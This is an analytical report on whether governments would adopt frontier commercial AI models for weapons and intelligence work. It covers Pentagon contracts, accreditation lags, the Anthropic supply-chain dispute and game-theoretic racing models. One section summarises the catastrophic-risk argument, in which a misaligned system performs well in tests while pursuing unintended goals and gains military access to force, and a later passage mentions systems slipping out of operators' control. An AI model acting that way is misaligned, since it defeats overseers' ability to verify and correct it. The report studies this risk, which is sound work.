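# Would governments and militaries avoid using the strongest commercial AI models for weapons and intelligence work?

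## What would it mean for a government to avoid the strongest models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which write text and software code on request. Private companies built these models mainly for civilian customers, but armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy them too. Some people who argue about the dangers of AI assume that governments could keep the strongest models out of weapons and spying, while others assume that no government would. Checking these assumptions against the record requires defining "avoid", because a government can avoid a model in several senses.

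Which models count as frontier models changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. Under that definition, several companies can have a frontier model at once, and a model can lose that status without changing, because its rivals improved. The US government has its own category, the "covered frontier model". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the National Security Agency, the US electronic eavesdropping service, determine when a system belongs in it.

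### Why states buy these models instead of building them

Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, attributes over 90% of notable models to industry. The computing power behind notable models has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, or roughly 36-fold over three years, and almost all of it depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan.

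Governments and universities used to own most AI supercomputing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Companies publish less about their machines than public owners do, so the real shift may be larger. These figures cover only ownership, and a government can also rent time on a private machine.

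*Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026) compares Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 with the world's defence budgets. Only the United States, China and Russia spend more on their armed forces than Meta plans to spend. Capital spending covers a whole company's buildings and equipment, so it does not indicate what one model costs, but it does indicate the scale of spending a defence ministry would have to compete with.

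The evidence on talent is more indirect. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order that governs AI in US national security, directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to set up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. This suggests that the government doesn't have enough AI engineers of its own. The order lets agencies develop AI internally only where security or the mission rules out an ordinary commercial product. The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, also plans to rely on the private sector. Its January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) counts on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI.

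The Pentagon buys an adapted version of the civilian product, which runs inside a computing environment that the government has approved. Its portal for staff, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported on August 31 that approved versions of Grok and ChatGPT had been added and cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Software needs a formal security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it may run on such a network. Classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet, have their own suppliers and security levels.

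The contract matters as much as the software. Developers normally attach a usage policy that limits what customers may do with the model. Under the January strategy, officials must instead write an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts, making the law the only limit. As Defense One (2026) explained, a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. Under the White House order, companies also must not be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system that personnel depend on unless the government knows and approves.

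Military users can still end up with less than a civilian subscriber has. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official said that 20 minutes with a privately paid Claude account at home matched four hours on government systems. This is a single anonymous estimate, and the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own), rather than the models. But the White House evidently sees a gap too, since it ordered agencies to close the gap between what the public has and what national security staff have.

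### Six jobs for a model

The same model can fill in a form and rank targets, so a rule about "military AI" means little until it names the job. Six kinds of job, in rough order of what a mistake could cost:

- Office work. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, which MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes, tells a recruiter which waiver an applicant needs.
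- Intelligence analysis. US agencies use AI to search satellite images and video for military sites, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper's second-hand summary of a US audit report.
- Decision support for targeting. Software sorts sensor reports and proposes targets, and an officer decides which to strike. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main data and targeting platform, built by the company Palantir, does work of this kind.
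- Cyber operations. An agent looks for weaknesses in a computer network, either to repair them or to break in.
- Control of autonomous weapons. A drone, once launched, picks out a vehicle and attacks it without further action by a person.
- Nuclear command. A model reads early-warning data and advises a head of state on whether an attack is under way. (This example is hypothetical.)

The order of adoption is debatable. In an interview that the podcast host Rodriguez published, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said he expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyber operations, because software already operates there and no logistics slow it down.

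The jobs also overlap. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical case. An organisation loads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans into an AI system, each properly protected, and then asks which units will be least ready for action in the next 60 days. The answer is intelligence that no single document contained, produced by what looked like office work. The Pentagon's strategy doesn't sharply separate the jobs either. One of its seven lead projects gives three million staff access to commercial models, and another develops agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

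### Four ways to avoid a model

A government can bar every AI model, however good, from a certain job and still use the best one everywhere else. A ban on software that can launch nuclear weapons would be one such rule. Suppliers also write these rules. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts, by the company's own account in July 2026, allow no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. Such a limit binds the government only in its dealings with that supplier.

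Another way for a military to avoid the strongest models is to choose a smaller or older one when a stronger one is available, perhaps because the model has to run on a drone with no data link. This choice is not always a sign of restraint. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a small specialised model that makes a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) more likely to kill can have a greater strategic effect than a far more powerful general model put to harmless use. If so, a military could become deadlier without using the strongest models at all.

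A government could also wait, holding back a model it could use today until there is evidence that the model is safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues for this because military AI should have to meet the tests and risk thresholds that safety engineers developed in the nuclear age. A slow approval process does not count as waiting in this sense. ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's list of approved tools only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), but officials had already announced in December that it was coming. The January strategy does the opposite of waiting. It sets a goal of getting the latest models within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion".

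Finally, a government can exclude one supplier, however good its models, and keep using other frontier models, as the Pentagon did when it broke with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic had insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused them and designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation bars Anthropic's products from defence contracts, and the two sides are still in court. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that by September 10 about 90% of the classified work had moved to other frontier suppliers, and that Maven had moved months before.

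The Pentagon dropped the supplier because the department refused to give up any category of use, and it gave up none in the switch. Officials hurried the replacements in. They did not want weaker models, either. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that relying on one company had been a mistake because that company's model might have fallen behind the frontier. It is harder to establish whether the replacements are as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but he was defending his own department's decision and gave no measurements.

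### Who needs the answer

A well-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI goes roughly as follows. An advanced system may perform well in every test and still pursue goals that its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Its performance makes it useful, so somebody under pressure from a rival will put it to work before anyone can verify its goals. If the work is military, the system gains information and access to force. The argument therefore depends on the prediction that governments will use such a system without waiting for that verification.

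*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an early version of this argument, in which AI systems gradually take on command and control functions during an arms race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) starts from the premise that when one country develops a new military AI capability, others feel they must rapidly match it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) states the argument most precisely. It argues that conflict makes delay more harmful, so if better alignment reduces capability, speed or autonomy, states at war have more reason to accept worse alignment in the systems they connect to command, logistics and intelligence. The paper rates this pathway "plausible and likely", but concedes that the reasoning assumes a tension between safety and capability, and that ordinary commercial competition might produce the same haste without a war.

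*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) shares the worry but argues that governments bring AI into warfare because of perceived threats, which the sellers of the technology may have exaggerated. A state that acts on an exaggerated threat could in principle act otherwise, so this account leaves more room for governments to abstain.

The Pentagon comes close to conceding the pessimists' premise in its strategy, which includes an instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the strategy does not define "alignment", and the word might mean agreement between offices, since the passage is about adoption rates and cycle times.

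The usual reference for the contrary premise is *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone gave it consequential decisions. If militaries worked this way, the second step of the pessimistic argument would fail. But Narayanan and Kapoor "explicitly exclude military AI" from their analysis, so anyone who extends their conclusion to weapons has to show separately that militaries would follow the same practice.

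Others hope that states will agree to restrain themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nuclear arms control as its model. It assumes that states can limit military AI in a comparable way, provided that researchers help develop new methods, since the traditional ones are not ready for military AI. Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, given what militaries stand to gain from them, and favours narrower safeguards. It may well be true that governments ought to wait for better evidence of safety, but the recommendations in this literature are not evidence that they will.

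### The claim and its tests

The claim under test is that when a commercial model becomes clearly more useful for weapons or intelligence work than what a state already has, the state's armed forces and agencies will acquire it, or a competitor of about the same strength, and use it for that work, whatever the stated policy. Under this claim, written restrictions will influence which company gets the contract, on what terms and how soon, but not whether the state acquires and uses such a model.

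American purchases in 2026 are a poorer test of this than they look. The White House order calls for the most advanced frontier models "without delay", so policy and capability pointed the same way, and a department that buys the best model under such an order may simply be obeying it. The informative cases are those in which a rule pulls against the better model. In such cases, the following would support the claim:

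- an agency keeps using a model after an order to stop, or obtains exemptions that let it continue;
- a government rewrites its own restriction once the restriction stands between it and a better model;
- a buyer that loses one frontier supplier goes to another and carries on with the same uses;
- states with strict written rules and states with loose ones end up with much the same systems.

And these would count against it:

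- a government has a stronger model approved and available, and for years keeps it out of a job where it would help;
- a military takes a weaker model although the stronger one would run on the same hardware and networks and do the job better;
- a failed test or an accident leads to a real pause, and nobody rushes to fill the gap;
- rival states agree on a limit and can check that the other side keeps to it.

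A long approval process, a small AI budget and official silence are all weak evidence that a government is avoiding the strongest models. Approval can be slow whether or not a government avoids them. Scharre puts AI at roughly 1% of US defence spending, but a military that buys a commercial model can depend heavily on AI while spending little on it, because the developer and its other customers cover most of the training cost. Silence is especially weak evidence for nuclear command and offensive cyber operations, where a state that used a frontier model would have strong reasons to hide it.

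## Why would a state expect to lose by abstaining?

How much a government loses by keeping a frontier model out of its armed forces depends largely on what its rivals do. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma. As Robert Jervis defined it in 1978, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, adds the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less safe is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which may leave both sides with the same military balance as before and less money, or facing a kind of war that is worse for each of them. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French work on it. The gas made soldiers on both sides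 suffer more without gaining either side much.

Scharre expects much of the pressure to adopt AI to come from speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines and the machines proved faster, even if they decided badly. Each side might then automate more of its operations to keep up, until commanders could no longer follow the fighting. High-speed trading caused a similar problem in financial markets, and regulators responded with automatic halts when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator above them to impose such limits.

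### A game with two states

A simple game between two states shows when this pressure makes abstaining irrational. Each state chooses whether to adopt a frontier model for military work. If both abstain, each gets 0. If only one adopts, it gets a − h, where a is its advantage and h is its expected harm from accidents. The state that abstains gets −l, where l is its loss from falling behind. If both adopt, their advantages cancel out and each gets −h.

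Whether a state does better by adopting depends on how the harm from accidents, h, compares with a and l. If the rival abstains, adopting is better when a − h > 0, which means a > h. If the rival adopts, adopting is better when −h > −l, which means l > h.

| Regime | a | l | h | Adopt alone | Abstain alone | Both adopt | Both abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
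| Trust decides | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Abstention dominates | 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |

With h = 1 and both a and l at 3, a state does better by adopting whatever its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and −1 instead of −3 if the rival adopts. Both states therefore adopt and get −1, when they would have got 0 had both abstained, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to abstain achieves nothing here because each state gains by breaking it, so a treaty would need some way to detect and punish violations.

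With a = 1, h = 2 and l = 3, a lone adopter ends at −1 and would rather have abstained, while a lone abstainer ends at −3 and would rather have adopted. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which either both states abstain or both adopt. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Let p be the probability that the rival adopts. Adopting then yields (1 − p)a − h on average and abstaining yields −pl, so adopting is better when p > (h − a)/(l − a), which is 1/2 with these numbers. A state will therefore adopt if it thinks its rival is even slightly more likely than not to adopt, and if both states think this, both will adopt, as each expected.

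With h = 4, and a and l at 3, abstaining is better in both comparisons. Even if the rival goes ahead, the abstainer loses 3, and joining in would cost it 4. (In a fourth ordering, h lies above l but below a, and each state wants to adopt only if the other does not. That would fit a state that values a lead more than it fears falling behind.)

The third regime is fragile because the game assumes that a state escapes the harm from accidents by abstaining. A system that slips out of its operators' control, or escalates a crisis by mistake, could also harm neighbouring states. Suppose that half of h reaches the abstainer, and that a second adopter adds no further risk. With h = 4 and l = 3, the lone abstainer now gets −3 − 2 = −5, which is worse than the −4 it would get by adopting. Abstaining together is still stable, but adopting together is now stable too, so the outcome again depends on whether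 the states trust each other to abstain. A shared danger gives both states a good reason to agree on restraint, but it does little to hold back a state that is sure its rival will adopt.

Armed forces may also set h lower than an outsider would. Scharre reports that accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32% of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020, which he regards as business as usual. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people, but the Pentagon continued the programme. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19. But Scharre also points out that commanders want weapons they can trust, which gives them their own reason to test.

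### Racing at the expense of safety

The game treats h as fixed, but a state in a hurry can raise it by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

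When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team settles on s = µ/(en), or on complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

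With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows its own or the other's capability, a 33% risk when each knows only its own, and about 42% when each knows both. In the last case, the leading team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes more risks than one that is far ahead.

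Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much the same argument in his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead Chinese projects. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. In the model, a lead equal to e is enough, so the more each side dreads the other's success, the larger the lead it needs before it will take full precautions.

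The model fits developers better than armed forces because it assumes that there is one prize and one winner, and that no team can stay out. A military that buys a commercial AI model doesn't win a race by doing so, and it can buy a better one next year. The effect of enmity probably carries over, since a state that fears its rival more will also put a higher value on l. The effect of information may carry over too, because governments now test each other's AI models and publish the scores.

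### What a delay costs

Most governments that hold back will adopt the models later rather than never, so their loss depends on how fast the models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The last increase was eightfold, which is three doublings in twelve months.

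If the length of task that the newest model can handle doubles every D months, it can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as a model that is L months old can.

| Lag | Factor if length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 4 | 2.2 |
| 18 months | 23 | 6 |

A lag of 30 days, the target in the Pentagon's January strategy, makes almost no difference on this measure. A lag of 18 months makes a large difference, and 18 months is quick for a major weapon. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment. But the 18-month figure depends heavily on the doubling time, as the last column shows, and it assumes that the trend holds. Anthropic accepts that progress could flatten, though it thinks this unlikely. If it did, the gap would close by itself for a state that had waited.

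A factor of 23 in task length also doesn't mean 23 times the military value. The figures come from METR, which tests AI models, and measure the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at an 80% success rate. An officer deciding whether a vehicle is a tank or a school bus needs far more than 50% reliability, and a model's ability to complete a twelve-hour programming task doesn't help with that decision. Software tasks also have clear goals, and nobody is trying to deceive the programmer, whereas an enemy hides, jams signals and lies. Better planning also doesn't increase the supply of shells. For much military work, a model mainly needs to be good enough to do the job, and capability beyond that may add little.

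Cyber operations are the main exception, because the work consists of software. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems within weeks. A state with tools even a few months behind its rival's might not have fixed vulnerabilities that the rival had already found. However, Anthropic sells these models and benefits if people think they are important.

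### What a rival can get without a contract

A lead also depends on what the other side can get for free. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its researchers combined many benchmarks into one index. For each day, they found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When they required the open model to score higher, not just come within statistical error, the lag grew to six months.

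Epoch AI expects its estimate to be too low, if anything, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with secret questions and because companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. Other evidence supports the first reason. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones, although faulty hosting of the open models may have inflated the larger figure. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, while the developer's own results suggested about two. The US government has a stake in the answer, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance.

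Some estimates in the autumn of 2026 were more favorable to China. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% on one benchmark, LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year. This gap in scores (81.1 against 83.4) can't be converted into months without knowing how long the leading models took to gain their last few points. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a possible gap of up to nine months. The pressures on Chinese developers included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

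A single figure also hides large differences between kinds of work. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97% on three sets of mathematics problems, about as well as the leading American model. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated its score at 32%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The free model was therefore weakest at hacking, which is one of the fields where armed forces have most use for a strong model.

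By the arithmetic above, a lag of four to ten months means that a state with no contract can use a model that handles tasks between a half and a sixth as long as a frontier model can, if it has the chips and engineers to run it. Open models reduce a, because a sole adopter's lead over a rival that uses them lasts months, not years. They also reduce l for a state that refuses only the strongest commercial models, since that state can fall back on an open one. But they leave a state that gives up AI altogether worse off, because it then falls behind small countries as well as great powers.

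### Whether it is a race at all

Scharre argues that competition over AI does not fit the definition of an "arms race". He uses the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows by more than 10% a year, when 4 to 5% is usual. One estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, which is far too little to meet that definition. AI is also a general-purpose technology like electricity, rather than a weapon like a missile.

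Scharre anticipates the reply that private investors pay for most AI. He answers that counting their money would raise the total but make it even less of an *arms* race, since most of it has nothing to do with weapons. He is right about the term, but the pressure on a state to adopt AI does not depend on it, and Scharre himself thinks the security dilemma describes the situation well. He most fears the belief in a race. CNAS (2019), the think tank where he works, summarised his view that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will make everyone rush out unsafe systems, not that it will fall behind. In his later interview with Rodriguez, he spoke of an "adoption competition", which will be won by the side whose organisations adopt the technology better.

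That idea has a longer history in the study of military innovation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in the Pentagon, argued that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. A cheap innovation that fits existing habits spreads quickly and gives its first user a brief advantage, while one that demands deep reorganisation can favour those who master it for a long time. Britain had the first flat-decked aircraft carrier in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were using theirs more effectively. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz added that military uses close to civilian ones would probably spread fast, which fits the commercial models of 2026. An armed force can download a model in hours, but reorganising to use it takes much longer.

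Jeffrey Ding makes a related case about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a technology with uses in every industry takes decades to raise productivity, and that the country that gains most is the one that trains enough ordinary engineers to spread it, even if another country invented it. For example, Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further because mechanical engineering spread so widely through its industry. His evidence is about productivity, so it bears on weapons only indirectly.

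Anthropic reports that when its engineers began to produce far more code with Claude's help, human review of that code became the bottleneck. Similarly, an intelligence agency whose software produced ten times as many leads would presumably run short of analysts to check them.

If Horowitz and Ding are right, a month's delay in getting a new model hardly matters to an armed force that needs years to learn how to use one. This weakens the case for adopting models quickly, and for rushing their testing. But a state that abstains for years still falls behind, because it can buy a model later but not the practice it missed. Scharre's figures on industrialisation suggest how large such a loss can become. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by 7% in Russia, which did not.

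### What officials in Washington and Beijing believe

Officials have to estimate a, l and h, so what they believe matters as much as the facts. American officials have become more definite about being in a race. In 2018 Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense who wanted more spending on AI, said that there might be an arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. Two years later Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance", according to the Arms Control Association.

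The White House directives of June 2026 are more cautious. They still call for faster adoption, but they also require testing and verification and set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. In the game's terms, the administration seems to have raised its estimate of h without lowering its estimate of l. If the Pentagon's January line about "imperfect alignment" refers to the behaviour of AI systems, the Pentagon was in effect claiming that l > h.

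Such documents may partly be salesmanship, since officials who want money or fewer rules have a reason to invoke China. There are signs that the belief also shapes conduct. Annett and Giordano (2026), writing in a personal capacity from the National Defense University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that rival states' plans for "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used in every part of a campaign, press US forces to adopt AI faster and make them less patient with thorough evaluation. Qian considers the fear largely psychological. She thinks many people in Washington never got over the shock of DeepSeek's success and still see China as about to overtake the US, although evaluations have consistently placed its models months behind.

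Evidence about Beijing is thinner, and much of it is second-hand. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of world leadership by 2030. That shows ambition, but not whether Chinese leaders think falling behind would endanger them. Chinese military scholars, including one who taught at an army command college, have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions, but scholars do not set policy. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported the 3% figure with evident satisfaction. China Daily is a state newspaper, so the article indicates what the government is happy for foreigners to read.

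The clearest statement that Beijing "is already racing" comes from an American, former assistant secretary of defense Michael Sulmeyer, quoted by the Arms Control Association. He may be right. But when a state's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to abstain, American officials who believe him have enough reason to adopt the strongest models, even if he is wrong.

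## How do commercial models reach military and intelligence networks, and how fast?

Before the Pentagon can use a newly released public frontier model on its own computers, it needs a contract for the model, the developer or a cloud company has to install it in a data centre approved for government data, security staff have to authorize it, and engineers have to connect it to the software that personnel already use. Some of these steps can run in parallel, but a delay in one usually holds up the rest, and each new version may require repeating some of them.

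### From public release to a classified network

The Pentagon's main contracts with developers date from July 14, 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government can spend up to $200 million on each award, or $800 million in total (CDAO, 2025). A developer's models can also reach military users through another company's contract. For example, GPT-4 entered a top-secret cloud through Microsoft, and Claude reached US Central Command through Palantir's Maven.

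Contracts stall over their terms and a lack of expertise. In December 2025 officials said that Claude would soon join GenAI.mil, but Vincent reports that the dispute over Anthropic's limits derailed the plan. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks commentary, adds that the department has too few acquisition officers who can write contracts based on consumption instead of a fixed price. Developers usually charge for access to their models by consumption.

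The Pentagon rates cloud services by Impact Level, which rises with the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, while Levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. Classified networks are cut off from the developer's data centre, so someone has to install the whole model inside a closed facility. McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that Microsoft spent 18 months doing this for GPT-4, partly overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. A Microsoft executive told Bloomberg's Manson (2024) that no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before.

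Accrediting a Pentagon-owned facility takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years if it is classified or complex, according to War on the Rocks. Engineers who join the project also need a security clearance, which takes most of a year. Using an already accredited commercial cloud avoids some of this delay, which may be one reason the Pentagon signed agreements with cloud companies as well as developers on May 1, 2026. The eight signatories include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle alongside OpenAI and Google, and the agreements cover Levels 6 and 7 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

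A single authorization to operate can take 12 to 18 months, because the process suits systems that rarely change. Security testing for GenAI.mil involves the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, according to a former official cited in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). In principle, one part of the Pentagon can accept another part's approval, and Congress has written this "reciprocity" into law, but War on the Rocks calls it largely aspirational.

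Forecasts of approval dates also slip. OpenAI announced a ChatGPT for the Pentagon on February 9, 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In mid-June, Mohammed Husain, who leads cyber delivery at the company, said that it would go live "extremely soon" and that he expected an announcement in early July (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*). ChatGPT went live there on August 31, 203 days after the first announcement. Tucker mentions months of security testing, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published how much of the time went to testing and how much to hosting, contract terms or OpenAI's own engineering.

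An approved model is of limited use until engineers connect it to data. Maven makes this easier because Palantir had already brought video, satellite images and intelligence reports together there. Elsewhere the data are harder to reach. According to War on the Rocks, the department has no unified architecture for giving frontier models access to its operational data, and its contracts often don't give it the right to train AI on data from its own operations. In a memo of October 5, 2026, quoted in Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated classification procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes".

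Commercial models can reach military networks quickly when leaders insist on it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk at the end of the winter, and Vincent quotes Emil Michael saying that Maven had changed models months before September. If that is right, the replacement took well under six months.

Users get an adapted version of the commercial product. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up for repeated tasks), and the Pentagon promised more features later. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* describes several reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" in the Grok version. OpenAI says it doesn't train its public models on anything that personnel enter. Navy guidance forbids personnel to enter personal or health information, which rules out some of the office work that a civilian company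 might use a chatbot for.

Each update raises the question of testing again, and the department has few people to do it. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing roughly in half in May 2025. The Responsible AI Division, which works on rules and checks for AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. That figure comes from an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, which The Vanguard USA's *GAO* reports second-hand from Defense News. The shortage of testers delays any update that has to pass a test, but if officials may waive the test, the update arrives sooner and users have to find its faults themselves.

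### The lags so far

| Model and network | Public release | Government availability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft's top-secret cloud | March 2023 | May 7, 2024 (installed, but awaiting Pentagon accreditation) | About 14 months, plus accreditation |
| Claude, through Palantir and Amazon | March 2024 (Claude 3) | Usually given as November 2024 | About 8 months |
| Gemini, GenAI.mil | Version not published | December 9, 2025 | Unknown (148 days after the contract announcement) |
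| ChatGPT, GenAI.mil | Version not published | August 31, 2026 | Unknown (413 days after the contract announcement) |
| Grok, GenAI.mil | Version not published | August 31, 2026 | Unknown (413 days after the contract announcement) |

For GPT-4, the 14-month lag understates the work, because Microsoft spent 18 months preparing. It must have begun around November 2022, some four months before the public could use the model. Microsoft's announcement said that intelligence agencies could now use the model, but DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) noted that Pentagon officials would have to wait for accreditation. If the length of task that the newest models could handle was doubling every seven months, as in the slower of the two trends above, an agency 14 months behind was using a model that could handle tasks a quarter as long as the newest could.

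The Claude row is the least certain. Fortune (2026) dates the Pentagon's partnership with Anthropic to 2024 without naming a month. The companies announced the arrangement in November, but the announcement doesn't show when analysts could first log in.

In March 2026, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* called Claude the only large-scale AI system that had been operating on the Defense Department's classified systems. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's arrival on classified networks almost two years earlier, unless Microsoft's service went mainly to intelligence agencies or was rarely used. Michael's complaint that the Pentagon had relied on one company's model supports CBS's account. Either way, the department had very few frontier models on its classified networks three years after GPT-4's release.

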